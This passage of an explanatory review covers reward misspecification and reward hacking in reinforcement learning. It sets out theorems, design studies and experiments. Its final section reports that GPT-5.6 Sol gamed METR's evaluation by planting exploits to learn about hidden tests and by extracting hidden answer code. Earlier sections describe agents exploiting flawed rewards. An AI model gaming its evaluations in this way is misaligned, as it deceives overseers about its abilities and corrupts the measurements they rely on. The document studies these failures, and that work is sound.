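In many problems the actual loss is much smaller than the bound. If the grower has overestimated the cost of water, and an hour of moist soil with the pump on should earn 0.55 instead of 0.5, the bound allows extra regret of up to 2 × 0.05 / 0.1 = 1. The learned policy, "pump only when dry", still has zero intended regret, because it returns 6.90 from moist soil and constant pumping now returns only 5.50.

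The extra term is always 2e as a share of the highest possible return, whatever the discount factor. The bound is therefore useless once e reaches one half, because the extra term alone is then as large as the highest possible return. In the boat race, looping has a training reward of 0.9 and an intended reward of 0, so e is 0.9 and the bound allows a loss of 1.8 per play, although the agent can lose at most 1.0.

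Everitt and colleagues rejected the assumption that the training reward has only a small error in every state, because it fails in cases like this and in another of their examples, where an agent hijacks its own reward channel. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) make the same objection in *Correlated Proxies*, arguing that in many realistic cases the training and intended rewards differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

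It is also hard to show that e is small, because e is the maximum error over all states and actions, including those the designer never thought of. Tests of a reward usually measure its average error on a sample (a later section discusses this for learned rewards). The proof only requires the rewards to be close on the states and actions that the learned policy and the ideal policy reach, but nobody knows before training which ones the learned policy will reach.

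### Agreement about order

A large difference between two rewards can also be harmless. If the training reward is 100 times the intended reward, both rank all policies in the same order. Training regret is then exactly 100 times intended regret, so every convergence and regret guarantee carries over to the intended task, with regret bounds divided by 100.

*STARC* (2023) describes a family of distances between reward functions that ignore such differences. A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards put all policies in the same order. Like the uniform error, it gives an upper bound on worst-case regret. It also gives a lower bound, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret.

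Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, consider the stricter requirement that an increase in training return never lowers intended return. For a given environment and set of policies, they call two reward functions hackable if some policy in the set has a higher return than another under one reward but a lower return under the other, and unhackable otherwise. An unhackable training reward may still give two policies equal returns when their intended returns differ.

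Skalse and colleagues leave the optimal policy out of their definition because they don't assume that training finds it. Reinforcement learning often settles on a suboptimal policy, and further training can then produce a sudden change in behaviour. If the rewards are unhackable, no such change can raise the training return while lowering the intended return.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with one unit of intended reward for each clean room. The training reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. The two rewards are unhackable if the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean. A set of rooms with higher training reward includes at least one more of the two counted rooms, and the kitchen can at most cancel that advantage in the intended reward.

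If the training reward counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. Ignoring differences in importance can also make the pair hackable. A training reward of 1 per room is unhackable when the kitchen is worth 2 and the other rooms are worth 1 and 1.5. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom, together worth 2.5, still earns more training reward than cleaning only the kitchen.

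### Why large policy sets leave no safe imperfect reward

The safe case in this example depends on the robot making yes-or-no choices. Suppose instead that it can also clean a room with some probability, and that the training reward again counts only the attic and the bedroom.

| Policy | Training return | Intended return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attic with probability 0.9, bedroom and kitchen always | 1.9 | 2.9 |
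| Attic and bedroom always, kitchen never | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The rewards now rank these two policies in opposite order, so the pair is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment. They call a reward trivial on a set of policies if all policies in the set have the same return, and two rewards equivalent if they rank the policies in the same order. Their first theorem applies to any policy set that contains an open set, meaning a policy together with all policies whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. On such a set, any unhackable pair of nontrivial rewards must be equivalent.

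The theorem holds because return is linear in the visit distribution. Picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visits to each state-action pair. Each reward function then has one direction in which return rises fastest, and this direction is the same at every point. Let u and v be these directions for the two rewards, as arrows of length 1, and let θ be the angle between them. A small step in the direction u − v changes the two returns in proportion to

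u · (u − v) = 1 − cos θ

v · (u − v) = cos θ − 1

If θ is not zero, the step raises one return and lowers the other, so the policies before and after it form a hackable pair. A set of policies that contains an open set always has room for this step, because small changes to the action probabilities can move the visit distribution in every direction the environment allows. The argument fails if θ is zero, but then the rewards are equivalent. It also fails if one reward has no direction of increase, but then that reward is trivial.

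Restricting attention to good policies doesn't help, because the set of policies within ε of the highest training return contains an open set for any ε > 0. The same is true of the set of nearly deterministic policies, which in every state take some action with probability at least δ, for any δ < 1. Both policies in the table are nearly deterministic and within 0.1 of the highest training return.

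The result is more encouraging for finite sets of policies, such as all deterministic policies in a finite MDP. In the second theorem, Skalse and colleagues claim that for any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit distributions, every reward function has a non-trivial partner that is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that this holds only if the visit distributions do not all lie on one line.

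The case of two policies, A and B, shows most clearly why the condition is needed, because their visit distributions always lie on a line. Suppose A scores higher than B under the intended reward. A training reward is then equivalent if A also scores higher under it, hackable if B does, and trivial if the two score equally.

The proof of the theorem gradually changes the given reward into its negative, which reverses every preference. Just before the first preference reverses, the policies involved are tied, and the reward at that point is the partner we want. If all the visit distributions lie on a line, every pair of policies ties at the same point, where the reward is trivial. Otherwise, there is a path that avoids trivial rewards. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes the correction as minor because the condition is easy to meet. It also recovers the first theorem from a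 more general one. The general theorem gives a matching result for wrong transition probabilities, which a later section covers.

The corrected theorem shows only that some unhackable partner exists, and there may be few of them. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce 12 of the 24 possible strict orderings of these policies. In each of the 12, only one pair of policies can be made equal without changing the rest of the order or making the reward trivial.

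Unhackability also neither guarantees low intended regret nor is necessary for it. In the yes-or-no version of the cleaning example, a robot that never cleans the kitchen has no training regret but loses one of the three units its owner wanted. A constant reward is unhackable when paired with any other reward, yet it gives the agent no guidance. Conversely, two rewards that differ by at most 0.01 everywhere are usually hackable, but with γ = 0.99 the uniform bound limits the extra loss to 2 out of 100.

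Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. Two policies that the rewards rank in opposite order make the pair hackable even if training would never reach those policies, or if the difference in intended return is tiny. They suggest counting only reversals above some size, or weighting reversals by how likely training is to encounter them. They stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. Their theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible improvement, so a weaker guarantee has to limit how far the agent optimizes or which policies it can reach.

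### Stopping before the optimum

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) limit how far the agent optimizes an imperfect reward. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning, it predicts that as an agent optimizes an imperfect reward, the intended return will first rise and then fall.

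"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" measures how often intended return falls as the training reward is optimized further. The experiments used small generated environments, including grids, cliffs, trees and random MDPs. In each environment, one random reward function served as the intended reward, and blending it with a second in varying proportions produced the training rewards. Intended return ended below its peak in 19.3 percent of the experiments. This frequency depends on how the rewards were drawn, so it is not an estimate for rewards that people design.

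Their explanation again treats policies as points. In a finite MDP, the possible visit distributions form a flat-sided solid with deterministic policies at its corners. Training starts inside the solid, for instance at a policy that acts at random, and moves in the direction that raises training return fastest. If the training and intended rewards are less than 90 degrees apart, intended return rises too. When the path reaches a side, it has to turn and follow that side. Training return still rises, but intended return may fall.

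Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, with θ below 90 degrees. A step at an angle φ to the training reward's direction raises training return by cos φ times the reward's magnitude for each unit of distance. The intended reward's direction may be as much as φ + θ away from the step, and intended return falls if this angle exceeds 90 degrees. Some possible intended reward therefore falls when

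cos φ < sin θ

Karwowski and colleagues stop training at this point. For θ = 30 degrees, that is when the gain per unit of distance drops below half the reward's magnitude, and for θ = 10 degrees, when it drops below 0.17 of the magnitude. If the gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking during training, the policy at the stopping point has the best worst-case intended return of any policy along the path.

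In the experiments, this rule prevented the fall in intended return every time. It also lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment, because training stops as soon as return under any possible intended reward would fall, even if return under the actual one would have kept rising. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

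The rule also stops the algorithm before the training optimum, so the designer loses the guarantee of a convergence theorem. The designer instead gets a guarantee that intended return has not started to fall, which is weaker than a guarantee that it is close to the best possible. For rewards scaled to magnitude 1, Karwowski and colleagues bound the intended regret by the width of the solid minus cos θ times the distance travelled, but this bound is close to the full width when training stops soon after it starts.

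If the limit θ is smaller than the real angle between the training and intended rewards, intended return can fall as far as it would without the stopping rule. In the two-option boat race, the two rewards are 180 degrees apart. A designer who assumed at most 30 degrees would let training continue until the boat loops constantly, because every step points exactly in the direction of the training reward. Setting θ larger than necessary only makes training stop too soon. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from expert judgements of the intended reward.

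### Staying near a known policy

Laidlaw and colleagues start from the idea that designers imagine typical behaviour and choose a reward that tracks the goal for that behaviour. In a traffic simulator with mostly human drivers, for instance, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed looks like a reasonable reward for a few automated cars.

They express this as a correlation ρ above zero between the training and intended rewards, over the state-action pairs that a reference policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. Given such a correlation, they define reward hacking as optimizing the training reward and getting a policy with lower intended return than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. Ranking a pair of policies in the wrong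 order is no longer enough to count as reward hacking. The rewards can also differ by any amount where the reference policy rarely goes, which allows for examples like the lagoon.

A high correlation doesn't prevent hacking. Suppose the boat can finish fast, finish slowly or loop. The reference policy finishes fast on 49.5 percent of plays, finishes slowly on 49.5 percent and loops on 1 percent.

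| Option | Training reward | Intended reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finish fast | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Finish slowly | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Loop | 0.9 | 0 |

The correlation between the training reward and the intended reward is 0.83. An agent that maximizes the training reward still loops on every play and earns an intended reward of 0, compared with 0.74 for the reference policy.

To prevent this, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract from the training return a penalty that grows as the agent's visit distribution departs from the reference policy's. They measure the departure by the chi-squared divergence, χ². When both visit distributions are rescaled to sum to 1, χ² is the sum of (agent's share)² / (reference share) over all state-action pairs, minus 1. A policy that always loops has χ² = 1/0.01 − 1 = 99, while one that always finishes fast has χ² = 1/0.495 − 1 = 1.02. The penalty is the square root of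 χ² times √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of the training reward under the reference policy. They prove that maximizing the penalized return gives a lower bound on the improvement in intended return.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tighten this approach. They consider every intended reward that has correlation ρ with the training reward, and choose the policy that does best against the worst of them. The bound they use takes three steps:

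1. Shift and scale both rewards so that, under the reference policy, each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The intended reward is then ρ times the training reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the training reward.
2. If a new policy's average training reward is a, its average intended reward is ρa plus √(1 − ρ²) times its average remainder. The designer doesn't know the remainder.
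3. The average remainder can be far from zero only if the new policy departs far from the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at least −√(χ² − a²).

The improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the intended reward, is therefore at least

ρa − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − a²)

For the three-option race, converted back to the original units, the bound gives these results.

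| Policy | Training reward | Intended reward | Guaranteed change from reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always finish fast | 0.60 | 1.00 | +0.15 |
| Best under the penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues: loop on 5.6% of plays, otherwise finish fast | 0.62 | 0.94 | +0.20 |
| Best under the robust method of Liu and colleagues: loop on 3.9% of plays, otherwise finish fast | 0.61 | 0.96 | +0.22 |
| Always loop | 0.90 | 0 | −0.74 |

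Both methods avoid constant looping without observing the intended reward. They still loop a little because a different intended reward with the same correlation would make looping very valuable. Compared with always finishing fast, this loses 0.06 per play for one method and 0.04 for the other. The bound guarantees an improvement on the reference policy, but if that policy is weak, the intended regret may still be large.

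The designer also needs to know ρ, which depends on the intended reward. Estimating ρ requires an independent measurement of how well the reference policy's behaviour serves the task. Liu and colleagues let the user choose ρ, where a lower value means less trust in the training reward.

Their theorem also requires the new policy to visit only state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. If the reference policy had never looped, only the two kinds of finish would count towards the correlation, which would be exactly 1. The data would then give no reason to distrust the training reward, even though looping would still be worthless. Liu and colleagues note that the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily bad at pairs the reference policy never visits, because the correlation does not limit it there.

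Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty on a small grid world, traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and a language model trained on human feedback. In all of them, the training and intended rewards were correlated under the reference policy, yet optimizing the training reward alone produced a lower intended return than the reference policy did. With the penalty, agents did better than the reference policy. Developers of language models already use a similar penalty that compares action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing visits instead, because visits also reflect which states the agent reaches. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the robust method had better worst-case returns than the visit-based penalty across several environments.

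### A learner that cannot represent the rewards it observes

Some papers use "misspecified" for a different problem, in which the agent observes the right rewards but its internal model is too simple to fit them. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) shows that such an agent can still learn to act optimally, even when its estimates are badly wrong.

In one example, two gambling machines pay 20 and 3 on every play. The agent assumes that the first machine pays three times as much as the second, so it estimates the payments as 3θ and θ and fits θ to its data by least squares. Data from the first machine alone would give θ = 6.67, data from the second alone would give θ = 3, and any mixture would give a value in between. No value of θ fits both machines, but θ is always positive, so the agent always correctly estimates that the first machine pays more.

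If the payments are 20 and 18, even the best choice of θ leaves an error of 8.5, which is more than the difference of 2 between the payments. The agent still picks the better machine. If the payments are 3 and 20, θ is again positive, so the agent picks the worse machine and earns 17 less than it could on every play.

Banerjee and Gopalan call a set of payments robust if the fitted model ranks the best machine first no matter what mixture of plays produced the data. They prove that for robust problems, ε-greedy and LinUCB have regret of order √T over T plays, however large the model's error is. ε-greedy is a standard algorithm that tries a random machine with probability 1/√t on play t, and LinUCB is another that adds an exploration bonus to estimates from a linear model. Earlier worst-case results show that regret grows in proportion to T for some problems with equally large errors. Banerjee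 and Gopalan also give a condition under which fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly fits a model to estimated action values, learns a nearly optimal policy in an MDP despite large errors.

Here regret is measured in the rewards the agent observes, so the result concerns the gap between the trained policy and the training optimum. An engineer can find the model's error by playing each machine many times and comparing the average payments with the estimates. Suppose the machines pay 20 and 3, but the designer's intended rewards are 3 and 20. The theorem still applies, and the agent's regret in payments grows no faster than √T. But the agent plays the first machine almost every time and loses 17 in intended reward on each of those plays. More data on the payments would not reveal this error, because the agent's data on them are already accurate.

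## How often do designers' rewards match the task, and what do trained systems do when they do not?

Intended regret only makes sense if some reward function scores behaviour as the designer would. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis implies that one always exists, because it holds that whatever people mean by a goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number received at each step. If this is right, the designer only has to find the right reward.

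### Tasks that no reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines the hypothesis by separating the task from the reward. A designer, Alice, has a task in mind and writes a reward for a learning agent, Bob. She can define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies, and no others, have the highest possible return. Abel and colleagues consider only Markov rewards, which depend on the current step and not on earlier ones. The theorems in the first section also assume Markov rewards.

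"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that, under each definition of a task it considers, some environment has a task that no Markov reward can express. In one example, an agent on a grid may choose any direction but must then always move in that direction. In another, with two states and two actions, the agent must take a different action in each state.

Suppose a delivery robot passes pillar A and then pillar B. Its owner wants it to pass one on the left and the other on the right, and doesn't mind which.

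1. The robot's choice at one pillar changes neither where it goes next nor what it can earn at the other pillar. An optimal policy therefore takes the better-paid side at each pillar.
2. "Left at A, right at B" is optimal only if left pays at least as much as right at A.
3. "Right at A, left at B" is optimal only if right pays at least as much as left at A.
4. If both policies are optimal, the two sides pay the same at A and, by the same argument, at B. "Left at both" is then optimal too, although the owner wanted to exclude it.

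The owner can solve this by recording in the state which side the robot used last and rewarding the robot for switching sides.

Other tasks cannot be expressed by any reward because they require separating two policies that never behave differently. If a greenhouse's soil starts moist and the controller pumps whenever it is moist, the soil never dries out. "Pump always" and "pump only when moist" then have the same return under every reward, so no reward can make only one of them acceptable.

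Abel and colleagues also tested random tasks, each defined as a set of acceptable policies. They drew 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward. People don't choose tasks at random, so this result is weak evidence of how often real tasks lack one. For any finite environment, an efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward or show that none exists. However, a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate may therefore be unable to write the right reward, even when the task is clear.

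### When a suitable reward exists

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify the conditions under which the hypothesis is true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between lotteries over histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does. A Markov reward with a discount factor that may vary from step to step can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

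- **Completeness.** For any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** Preferences don't run in a circle.
- **Independence.** If A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same toss between B and C.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

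The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which guarantee that a single number can score each whole history. The fifth lets us split that score into steps, so that the value of a history is the reward for its first step plus γ times the value of the rest.

The robot's owner violates the fifth condition by preferring that the robot pass B on the opposite side from A. The owner's preference at B therefore reverses depending on the first step. Under the condition, adding a first step can weaken a preference but can't reverse it, because the factor is never negative. Bowling and colleagues exclude counterexamples like the greenhouse by assuming that policies with identical histories are equally good.

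Some common engineering goals also violate the conditions. Suppose a taxi company wants the fastest service whose average energy use stays under a limit. It prefers a slow plan within the limit to a fast plan slightly over it. If it mixes each plan half and half with the same very economical plan, both mixtures meet the limit. The company then prefers the mixture containing the fast plan, and this reversal of its preference violates independence.

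Risk aversion can cause a similar problem. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1 itself, and the two numbers are added. Suppose the designer scores a policy by its average total minus three times the variance of the total. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1, with no variance, for a score of 1. This better policy has to remember the first number, so no Markov reward on the original states makes it the only optimal policy. Adding the first number to the state solves the problem.

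In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate prove that no single Markov reward can express certain tasks with several objectives, with risk aversion, or with "modal" requirements, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. They count these as legitimate tasks and conclude that the hypothesis is false, while Bowling and colleagues state the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to be true. The two papers disagree less in their mathematics than their titles suggest. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the hypothesis must also reject goals whose values can't be compared or measured on a common scale.

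Another response is to use more than one reward. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, drop the continuity condition and represent preferences by a list of rewards in order of priority, where a later reward matters only if the earlier ones tie. They show that optimal policies keep many of the useful properties they have with a single reward, but the guarantees in the first section are for a single reward.

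Bowling and colleagues extend their result to designers who observe things the agent does not. A reward can then express the designer's goal but depend on facts missing from the agent's state. The theorems for Q-learning and UCRL2 would not apply in that case, because they require the average reward to depend only on the state and action in the agent's data.

### Thirty people design a reward for a small grid

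Even when a suitable reward exists, a designer still has to find it. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error, adjusting it after training an agent and looking at the result.

Booth and colleagues studied the consequences in a grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner of the grid and water in another, with walls blocking some moves. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food, and only if it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The aim is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. A simple correct reward for this task is 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise.

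Thirty people from four US universities, most of them PhD students, took part in one-hour sessions. All had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a course covering it in depth. They chose an algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They knew the researchers would train an agent with their choices and pay a bonus to the ten best performers. The first 12 participants struggled with a 6 × 6 grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid.

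Booth and colleagues then computed a nearly optimal policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well on the task as the policy for the correct reward. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards passed. In the hardest layouts, with food and water in opposite corners, 47% passed, although participants were supposed to write a reward that worked in every layout.

One participant submitted these numbers, written in the paper as [-1.0, 0.3, -0.35, 1.0]:

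| State | Submitted reward | Correct reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 | 0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 | 0 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |
| Neither | 1.0 | 1 |

The participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. The optimal policy for this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

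A rough calculation, ignoring discounting, shows why. In the hardest 4 × 4 layout, the food is nine steps from the water. An agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 on most steps, and at least 0.17 on average even if it is thirsty a tenth of the time. An agent that goes to eat can expect the following:

- Nine steps to the food, hungry but not thirsty: 9 × 0.3 = 2.7.
- About ten steps of eating before it becomes thirsty: 10 × 1.0 = 10.
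- Nine steps back to the water, hungry and thirsty: 9 × (−1.0) = −9.

The total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. The real figure is lower, because the agent will often become thirsty before it reaches the food. Under the correct reward, an agent that drinks forever earns nothing.

Booth and colleagues recorded what participants said as they worked, and 83% talked about setting rewards by how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time or that the number of visits to a state matters. The researchers identify this as the main cause of the invalid rewards. An agent maximizes total reward, so a mildly good state that it can stay in may earn it more than an excellent state that is hard to reach. One participant noticed that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could keep the agent at the water, but still set the reward for that state to 0.5. The resulting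 reward function failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

Nearly all participants (97%) added rewards for intermediate progress, such as quenching thirst, even though every available algorithm could learn from the correct reward alone.

### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

Trial and error can also produce a reward that works well with one algorithm and badly with another. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, because it resembles a model fitting its training data but not new data. They studied the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final reward was valid in the easy layouts, and trained agents on each person's rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), an earlier reward clearly beat the final one with at least one algorithm. One participant abandoned a reward that led to about 138,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes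 and submitted one that led to about 1,000 with the same algorithm.

This test didn't check whether the final reward worked better in the participant's own setup, so some of the 15 may just have made a poor final choice. The threshold was also low, since an earlier reward only had to outperform the final one by 20,000 steps out of a possible million, with any one of the three algorithms.

A larger experiment gives stronger evidence that a reward's usefulness depends on the learning setup. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 different rewards, using several discount factors and learning rates, and ranked the rewards by how long the agents avoided hunger during training. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

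| Settings compared | Kendall's tau |
| --- | --- |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.07 means that two settings agree on which of two rewards is better about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some disagreement between discount factors is expected, because changing the discount factor can change the optimal policy. At a discount factor of 0.5, a reward nine steps away counts for only 0.002 of its value, so walking to distant food is worth almost nothing. The learning rate doesn't change which policy is optimal, but it affects how fast the agent learns, and therefore these scores, which include every hungry step during training. Q-learning's convergence theorem doesn't help a designer choose between rewards by how fast the agent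 learns from them, because it sets no limit on training time.

Booth and colleagues compared different algorithms on 107 rewards. Tau was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs and 0.25 for the sixth. With so few rewards, these estimates are much less certain.

The study covers one small task with a known correct measure of success. Real tasks often have no agreed measure, and Booth and colleagues note that their method would not directly apply without one. Participants also had only an hour in a laboratory, while an engineering team can test a reward for months. But the grid was far simpler than most real tasks, and half of the participants still submitted a reward that failed in some layouts. Booth and colleagues recommend that designers define two separate rewards, one to state the task and one to help the algorithm learn.

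### Rewards for self-driving cars

Published research contains similar mistakes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them in detail. For eight papers, the researchers described how they had designed their rewards, and in every case they had used trial and error.

Almost anyone would prefer that a car stay parked than that it drive successfully until it crashes halfway to its destination. Knox and colleagues compared the returns for these two outcomes. Of the nine rewards for which they could do the calculation, seven gave the crash a higher return.

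A reward for progress can easily score a trip that ends in a crash higher than staying parked. Suppose a car earns 10 points per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and loses 30 points for a crash. Crashing halfway then earns 50 − 30 = 20 points, while staying parked earns 0.

Raising the penalty to 150 points corrects the order, since the crash now earns −100. But a successful trip earns 100, so a car that crashes once for every successful trip scores the same as one that stays parked. That is one crash per 15 kilometres, and driving scores higher than staying parked for any car that crashes even slightly less often. The penalty would have to be 10 million points to require a million kilometres per crash.

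Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the nine published rewards. Under every one of them, a car that drove less safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States would count as acceptable. The strictest reward would allow about 2,000 times as many crashes as the paper's rough estimate for such a driver. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply.

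Designers have a reason to keep the penalty low. Early in training the agent drives badly, and with a severe penalty it may correctly learn not to move at all. Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the proper penalty in the true reward but starting training with a smaller one and raising it as the agent improves.

Thirteen of the 19 papers also rewarded ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These habits usually help, but a car sometimes has to change lanes to avoid a pedestrian. Some methods of adding such rewards provably leave the optimal policies unchanged. Of the ten papers examined in detail, eight added such rewards, and none of the eight discussed this guarantee.

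A car trained on a reward that ranks a crash above staying parked may still drive safely, because a safe trip, if the agent can learn to complete one, earns more than either. The error matters when the best available policy still carries a real risk of crashing, because the reward then favours driving when the car should stay parked. Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the trained cars, and they suggest that trial and error may have removed the obvious ones. Watching trained agents reveals only errors that affect their behaviour, so a mistaken crash penalty can go unnoticed.

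The nine rewards are from papers published by early 2021, and most were for simulated driving. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that autonomous-driving research pays too little attention to reward design. Neither the driving research nor the grid study shows how often designers' rewards match their tasks in general.

### More capable agents with the wrong reward

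Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens when more capable agents train on a wrong reward, using simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and the Atari game Riverraid. They defined an intended reward for each environment and wrote nine training rewards that differed from the intended ones. Some gave the right factors the wrong weights, some replaced a goal with a related measure, and some measured the goal over too small an area.

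They then trained neural networks of different sizes, whose parameter counts varied by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. Larger networks generally collected more training reward, but for five of the nine rewards they collected less intended reward. In four of those five cases, intended reward fell suddenly at a certain network size, and behaviour changed at the same point.

In one simulation of cars merging onto a highway, the intended reward favoured short commutes, but the training reward used average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway kept moving fast, but the average commute became much longer because the cars on the ramp never finished their trips.

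The experiments also measured capability in ways other than network size. In the same traffic simulation, letting the agent control its acceleration more precisely lowered the intended reward but left the training reward about the same. In Riverraid, an agent was trained on a reward that put too little weight on smooth movement. The intended reward rose at first, then fell as training continued.

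More capability didn't always cause harm. In another Riverraid experiment, the training reward favoured surviving without shooting, while the intended reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. Some agents instead exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

Pan and colleagues deliberately chose wrong rewards, so five failures in nine is not an estimate of how often designers' rewards fail. The experiments do show that a wrong reward can look acceptable when tested with a weaker agent. In the three-part shortfall, a larger network can reduce the trained policy's loss against the training optimum while increasing the loss from the mismatch between reward and task.

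### How GPT-5.6 Sol's score depends on the treatment of cheating

Recent language models also exploit the way their work is scored. In June 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks (METR, 2026). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the suite had more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR uses the results to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half of the time.

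METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

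The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. Counting cheating as success instead of failure multiplies the estimate by at least 24. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, so the interval in the middle row is very wide. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and it regards its task suite as unreliable at lengths anywhere near 270 hours.

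Even the lowest estimate depends on METR finding the cheating, since an undetected exploit counts as a success. METR says the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. It conducted the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. OpenAI also acknowledges some cheating in its documentation, according to Buntz (2026) in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

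### What these cases can show about the theorems

Like the boat race, these cases show that an agent can score high without doing the intended task. None of them contradicts a convergence or regret theorem, because that would require an algorithm that meets the theorem's conditions and still falls short of the training reward it guarantees.

They differ in how clearly they identify the reward as the cause.

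| Evidence | Training reward known? | Separate measure of the task? | Best policy for the training reward computed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Booth and colleagues, grid | Yes | Yes | Yes, approximately |
| Knox and colleagues, driving | Yes | Only for a few comparisons | No |
| Pan and colleagues, simulations | Yes | Yes | No |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | No | Yes, through its rules on cheating | No |

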